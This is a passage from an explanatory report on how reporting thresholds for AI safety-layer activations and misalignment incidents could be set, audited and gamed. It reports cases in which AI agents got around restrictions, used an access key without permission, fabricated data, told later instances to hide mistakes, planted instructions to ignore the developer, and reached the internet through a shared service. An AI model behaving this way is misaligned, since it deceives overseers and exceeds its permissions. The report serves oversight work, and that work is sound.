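| Suspicious activity reports | 4.8 million in fiscal year 2025 | Search when needed; some start new cases |
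| EU moderation database | 630 million in six months from eight platforms | None for individual records |

The drug-trial reports were by far the fewest, but they still wasted a great deal of expert time because someone had to consider each one. The EU database is tens of thousands of times larger and causes no such problem. As with alert fatigue, the harm comes from having to respond, so a low threshold is much easier to tolerate if the reports are simply archived and nobody has to review each one.

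Machine-readable records helped most when software could do part of the sorting. Hash matching removes repeated images from NCMEC's workload, and a name search finds the few relevant SARs among millions. But a standard form helps only if companies fill in the fields the recipient needs. Amazon's reports arrived through a standard system and were useless because they contained neither the file nor any clue to an offender.

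The rules also create different incentives to misreport. Banks, drug companies and online services have to decide whether something is suspicious enough to report, and they risk more by staying silent than by reporting too much. A platform in the EU must submit a record whenever it acts, so it doesn't have to make that decision. Over-reporting out of caution is much less of a problem there, and the most obvious faults are missing and late records. X, for instance, submitted nothing on 52 days in the second half of 2025. Regulators can detect these failures by comparing two sets of figures, but they would have to read a bank's reports to find out how many were pointless.

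Privacy makes it hard for one archive to serve every purpose. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) help investigators because they name people, which is also why only authorised agencies can search them. The EU can let anyone download its database of content moderation decisions because the records contain no personal details, but police couldn't use them to find an offender, and a researcher who doubts a decision can't check it against the original post.

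## Where could the reporting threshold for AI safety layers be set?

A law could require AI companies to report every activation, or only events that cause harm or serious danger. A middle course would be to require regular counts, a human-checked sample, and individual reports of a few defined events. Most current AI incident laws require reports only after serious harm. Several researchers have proposed rules that would require reports earlier, and in September 2026 OpenAI began a voluntary process.

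### The case for each option

The most practical way to report everything would be to send a short machine-readable record of each activation to a database, without names or text. Nobody would have to respond to these records. The company would have no discretion to leave out an event because it was embarrassing or seemed minor. If a model later turned out to have helped with a crime, investigators could search the records for warnings that had seemed unimportant. Outsiders could also use them to compare companies.

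*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar argument for reporting all AI incidents, however small, on the grounds that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in aggregate. It also warns that a wider reporting duty adds to the burden on companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read the reports.

Reporting every activation of a filter that triggers 1,000,000 times a day would produce 365 million records a year. The EU's database of moderation decisions shows that storing that many is feasible. Comparing companies would be harder because their filters and thresholds differ. Including the conversation text would let readers check individual blocks, but it would also create an enormous collection of private conversations.

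A rule that required reports only for harm or serious danger would produce few enough reports for a small staff to investigate each one properly. Most private conversations would stay private. Companies would also have no reason to make a filter less sensitive to avoid paperwork, because blocking a message would never require a report.

But the reports would arrive late, and some might never arrive. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company may see its model help with a weapon without ever learning whether anyone was hurt, while the people who see the injuries have no access to the conversation. The paper adds that AI companies hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it.

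The middle option would give readers totals for routine activations and details of the events that need investigation. Someone would have to define those events in advance, and a bad definition could leave out the most important ones.

### Events that weaken a safety claim

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes defining an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a company's "national security case". The company would write this case before releasing an advanced model, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. It would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident.

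In one of Ortega's examples, a company has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help a technically skilled person who isn't a cyber expert carry out a certain attack on critical infrastructure. The company then finds the model coaching someone through that attack on an electricity substation. It would have to report this even if the attack never took place.

Ortega includes near misses because other dangerous industries already report them. In 2024, a nuclear plant in Connecticut told the regulator that a containment structure had been nonfunctional for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor core would melt. US laboratories must report a spill in which a genetically engineered organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill. These examples show that near-miss reporting is workable, but they don't show how many accidents it prevents.

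The comparison is a much stronger argument for reporting failed safeguards than for reporting refusals. A correct refusal doesn't weaken a claim that the model is safe, so under Ortega's definition the company wouldn't report it.

The number of reports would depend heavily on how the company worded its claims. The example filter misses 50 dangerous messages a day. If the company had claimed that its safeguards always stop dangerous requests, each miss it discovered would be an incident, and there could be more than 18,000 a year. If it had claimed that the filter catches at least 90% of dangerous requests, a single miss would be consistent with the claim, and the company would have to report only evidence that the filter's recall had fallen below 90%. Such evidence is rarer and more useful to a regulator.

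Ortega acknowledges that companies would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible. He suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But staff would have to judge what "unacceptable" means, possibly within hours. Ortega criticises a rival definition, events that "could plausibly lead to" harm, for requiring that kind of judgement. He also does not say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim.

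Early reporting would mainly benefit other companies. In Ortega's invented scenario, a company discovers that someone has used its model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. Six hours later it tells the agency, which warns the grid's operator. Investigators then find the jailbreak that got past the company's filter, and the agency requires all relevant AI companies to test for similar ones. If the rule had required reporting only after a blackout, the other companies would have remained exposed to the same jailbreak.

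Ortega's proposal covers only models that companies have released to the public. It would therefore have missed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

### Near misses that no filter records

A reporting rule based only on activations would also miss problems that only people notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the rest. Many of those incidents may have been ordinary technical faults, so the share could differ for safety failures.

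In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that companies should treat near misses as evidence about the whole system around a model, including its reviewers. They want reporting to be easy, staff who raise concerns to be protected, and companies to act on the reports, for example by changing tests or instructions.

Kasneci and Kasneci suggest planting errors in reviewers' work to check that they are still paying attention. They call their measures illustrative and say these still need testing in real workplaces. The number of near misses reported would be an especially poor target, because a company could lower it by discouraging staff from speaking up.

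### How to join small events

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs international attention. The criteria sort incidents into three groups: those that need a coordinated response from several countries, those that need countries to share information or support, and those that need no international response. When the researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, five fell into the first group, two into the second, and three into the third.

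Under one criterion, a company would escalate an incident immediately if its model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole the model's weights, or if the developer lost control of the model. A single incident would be enough, just as the World Health Organization requires countries to report even one case of smallpox. If a user received working instructions for a nerve agent, the company would have to escalate the incident even if nobody had used them. If the model refused the request, the incident wouldn't meet the criterion.

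Another criterion is the combined severity of incidents that share a cause and occur within a set period. At the peak, users of xAI's Grok created about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images of people an hour. One image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, too low to escalate, but the researchers judged the images severe as a group.

That judgement didn't follow directly from the scale. When the researchers applied its written descriptions, the images reached level three in several kinds of harm but level four in none, and the criteria require level four. The framework has no rule for adding up scores across kinds of harm, so two assessors could reach different decisions about the same evidence.

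The length of the period also matters. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, an agent in training left a note in a shared software service on 12 May asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's timeline. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet by getting the same service to send a request on its behalf. An alert followed on 27 June, and the service failed on 5 July. A rule that joined events no more than 30 days apart would have produced two pairs, because 32 days passed between the second and third events. A 60-day rule would have joined all four, if staff had recognised the common cause.

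Some harms have no clear beginning or end. If chatbots are reinforcing some users' delusions every day, a rule triggered by harm would apply either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues instead suggest reporting abnormal changes in the harm's rate, severity or distribution, much as banks track fraud losses against a normal level.

Companies would first need to agree on what to count. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, while Anthropic has measured "disempowerment potential" in conversations. These measures overlap, but nobody can add or compare them. Regulators would also need enough past data to know what rate is normal.

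The ten incidents are a useful test of whether the criteria catch known cases, but they can't show how many pointless reports the criteria would produce from a company's live logs. One of the three incidents that needed no response closely matches the Tumbler Ridge case, in which OpenAI flagged a future attacker but didn't call the police. The researchers excluded that incident because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the attack.

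### OpenAI's disclosure process

OpenAI created its disclosure process after outsiders revealed activity it had not disclosed. In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software wiki. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the activity because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*.

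On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that people didn't intend, such as an agent getting around a restriction, so the framework doesn't cover ordinary refusals or blocked user messages. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the framework as a new way to report safety issues internally.

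Any OpenAI employee can flag a case and ask for public disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* describes three tracks.

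| Case | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
| Needs a closer look | Up to 12 business days |
| Complex, for example because it involves another organisation | Longer |

OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice before it finishes an investigation, and it can publish a report before it has fully fixed the behaviour. It may delay details for legal or security reasons. Previously, it often waited until it had several cases to publish together or a new model to release.

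The first six reports described these cases:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into the summaries it uses to continue long jobs, including instructions to disregard its developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling later instances of itself to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- A model looking for earnings figures used an access key that it had found online without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.
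- A model that had worked out a list of large lakes uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents that were supposed to use only local files shared them through a public file-hosting site.

A rule limited to serious harm would probably have covered none of these. Reporting them early gives other developers time to check whether their own models behave in similar ways.

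OpenAI warned that the six cases don't show how often its models misbehave. But for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Free Press Journal reports that about 2% of the internal summaries were affected. That percentage is much more informative than the 27 summaries in the first case, which could be out of a thousand or ten million.

The starting point of a deadline also matters. OpenAI discovered the 27 summaries on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, and published the case more than five weeks later. A limit of 12 business days from discovery would have required publication by 25 August. If the 12 days began only once staff had classified a case, the case could remain unclassified for months without exceeding the limit.

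A publication deadline also can't shorten the time it takes to notice a problem. Financial Express reports that OpenAI discovered the upload about lakes on 25 May 2026. The Indian Express dates what seems to be the same case to October 2025. If it is the same case, OpenAI took about seven months to discover the upload.

The process makes it easier for an employee to raise a case like the wiki posts, but OpenAI's leaders could still decide not to publish it. A rule requiring the company to report repeated behaviour would remove one of the reasons it gave for staying silent. OpenAI plans to work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective criteria, and is working on ways to report such incidents to the US government.

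### A middle design for a million activations a day

The following illustrative design is for a company whose safety layers activate 1,000,000 times a day. Its numbers are assumptions, and nobody has tested it.

| Part | Amount | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Log of every activation | 1,000,000 records a day | The company, and an auditor on request |
| Counts by category and model version | One table a month | The public |
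| Random sample that people label | 400 activations a month | Reviewers see the text; the public sees the results |
| Individual reports of defined events | A few a week | The regulator |

The monthly table would include total messages and users so that readers could calculate rates. It would also list filter changes, which Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging, to help explain any jumps.

For the sample, reviewers would judge whether each of the 400 activations was correct. The margin of error for the result is

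margin = 1.96 × √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

where *p* is the share of correct activations and *n* is the size of the sample. If half are correct, the margin for 400 is about five percentage points. It would be almost the same for a company with ten times as many activations. At 200 judgements a day, the work would take one reviewer two days a month.

A sample of 400 is too small if correct activations are very rare. In the running example, only about 0.1% are correct, so the sample would have a 68% chance of containing none. In that case, the company could conclude only that the true share was probably below 0.75%. It could learn more by sampling another 400 of the alerts that remain after a second model sorts them, where the share could be closer to half. Separate results for ten categories would need 400 alerts from each, because splitting one sample of 400 would leave 40 per category and a margin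 of error of about 15 points.

The regulator should choose the sample, since a company could pick flattering examples. The company could first file a digital fingerprint of its log, so that later changes would be detectable. The regulator could then select request numbers at random. The company would have to keep the text of all activations until the regulator had chosen.

Four kinds of event would require an individual report.

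**A layer that failed.** The company could report when a safety layer fails, such as when someone switches off a filter by mistake or a filter's recall on planted test messages falls below a set level. It would file one report for each cause, with the number of requests affected. This would be a workable way to decide whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues leave open.

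The threshold could be set at dangerous cases that only the last layer stopped. Suppose the model answers the 50 dangerous messages that the first filter misses each day, and an output filter blocks 40 of the answers. If all of these had to be reported, one company would file 14,600 reports a year. If the rule covered only the most severe 1%, it would file 146, or about three a week. Reviewers would still have to find these cases among the output filter's false positives.

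The threshold could be set at the level of a linked campaign, so that several accounts working towards the same harmful goal would count as one event, even if each request looked minor. The company would need a rule for how much evidence it needs to treat two accounts as linked.

The company might report any rise or fall of more than 20% from a category's usual number of activations for that day of the week, unless a logged update explained it. This would work for a category with 100,000 activations a day, where chance alone changes the count by well under 1%. In a category with 25 a day, chance would cause a change of more than 20% on about one day in four, so small categories would need a wider limit or weekly totals.

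The first report of an event could be short. Sidhu and colleagues propose a form that companies can update as they learn more, with boxes to mark some facts as known, estimated or unknown. The regulator could then get a warning before the company has determined the cause.

### How companies could game the counts

A less sensitive filter activates less often, so publishing activation counts can make a worse filter look safer. If two companies each handle 1 billion messages a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, the one with the less sensitive filter would miss more of the dangerous messages but report fewer activations.

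| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations a day | 1,000,949 | 500,800 |
| Dangerous messages caught | 950 | 800 |
| Dangerous messages missed | 50 | 200 |

Company B reports half as many activations but misses four times as many dangerous messages. A newspaper that ranked the companies by activations would put them in the wrong order. If that ranking influenced customers or regulators, Company A would have a reason to copy Company B.

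Fixed definitions would prevent some of this. The rule could count each user request once, however many filters or fallback models it passed through, and include any software that blocks text in a listed category, whatever the company calls it. The rule would also need to define the last layer. Otherwise, a company could put a nearly useless filter at the end of the chain and claim that the previous filter's blocks were no longer near misses.

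But companies could use the same definitions and still set different thresholds. An auditor could reveal the difference by planting the same 1,000 dangerous test messages at each company. Company A's filter would catch about 950 of them and Company B's about 800. Publishing these results beside the activation counts would remove most of the advantage of a weaker filter. The auditor would have to keep the messages secret and replace them regularly, because a company that knew them could train its filter to recognise them.

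An auditor with the raw logs could also recalculate the published totals and check whether the company had explained each change honestly. Sidhu and colleagues want the rules that merge or hide alerts to be open to audit, and would forbid companies from hiding severe alerts or new kinds of anomaly. Auditors could do most of this work using scores, times and versions, and read text only in the sample. They couldn't find events the company never recorded, but a planted message missing from the logs would show that the logs were incomplete.

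These checks would be less effective for reports that depend on staff noticing something odd. After OpenAI published its six cases, ITPro ran a headline about "rogue AI incidents". A company that had the same problems but published nothing would have avoided that headline. Requiring every large developer to report the same kinds of event would reduce the penalty for being open, though companies that looked harder for problems would still have more to report.
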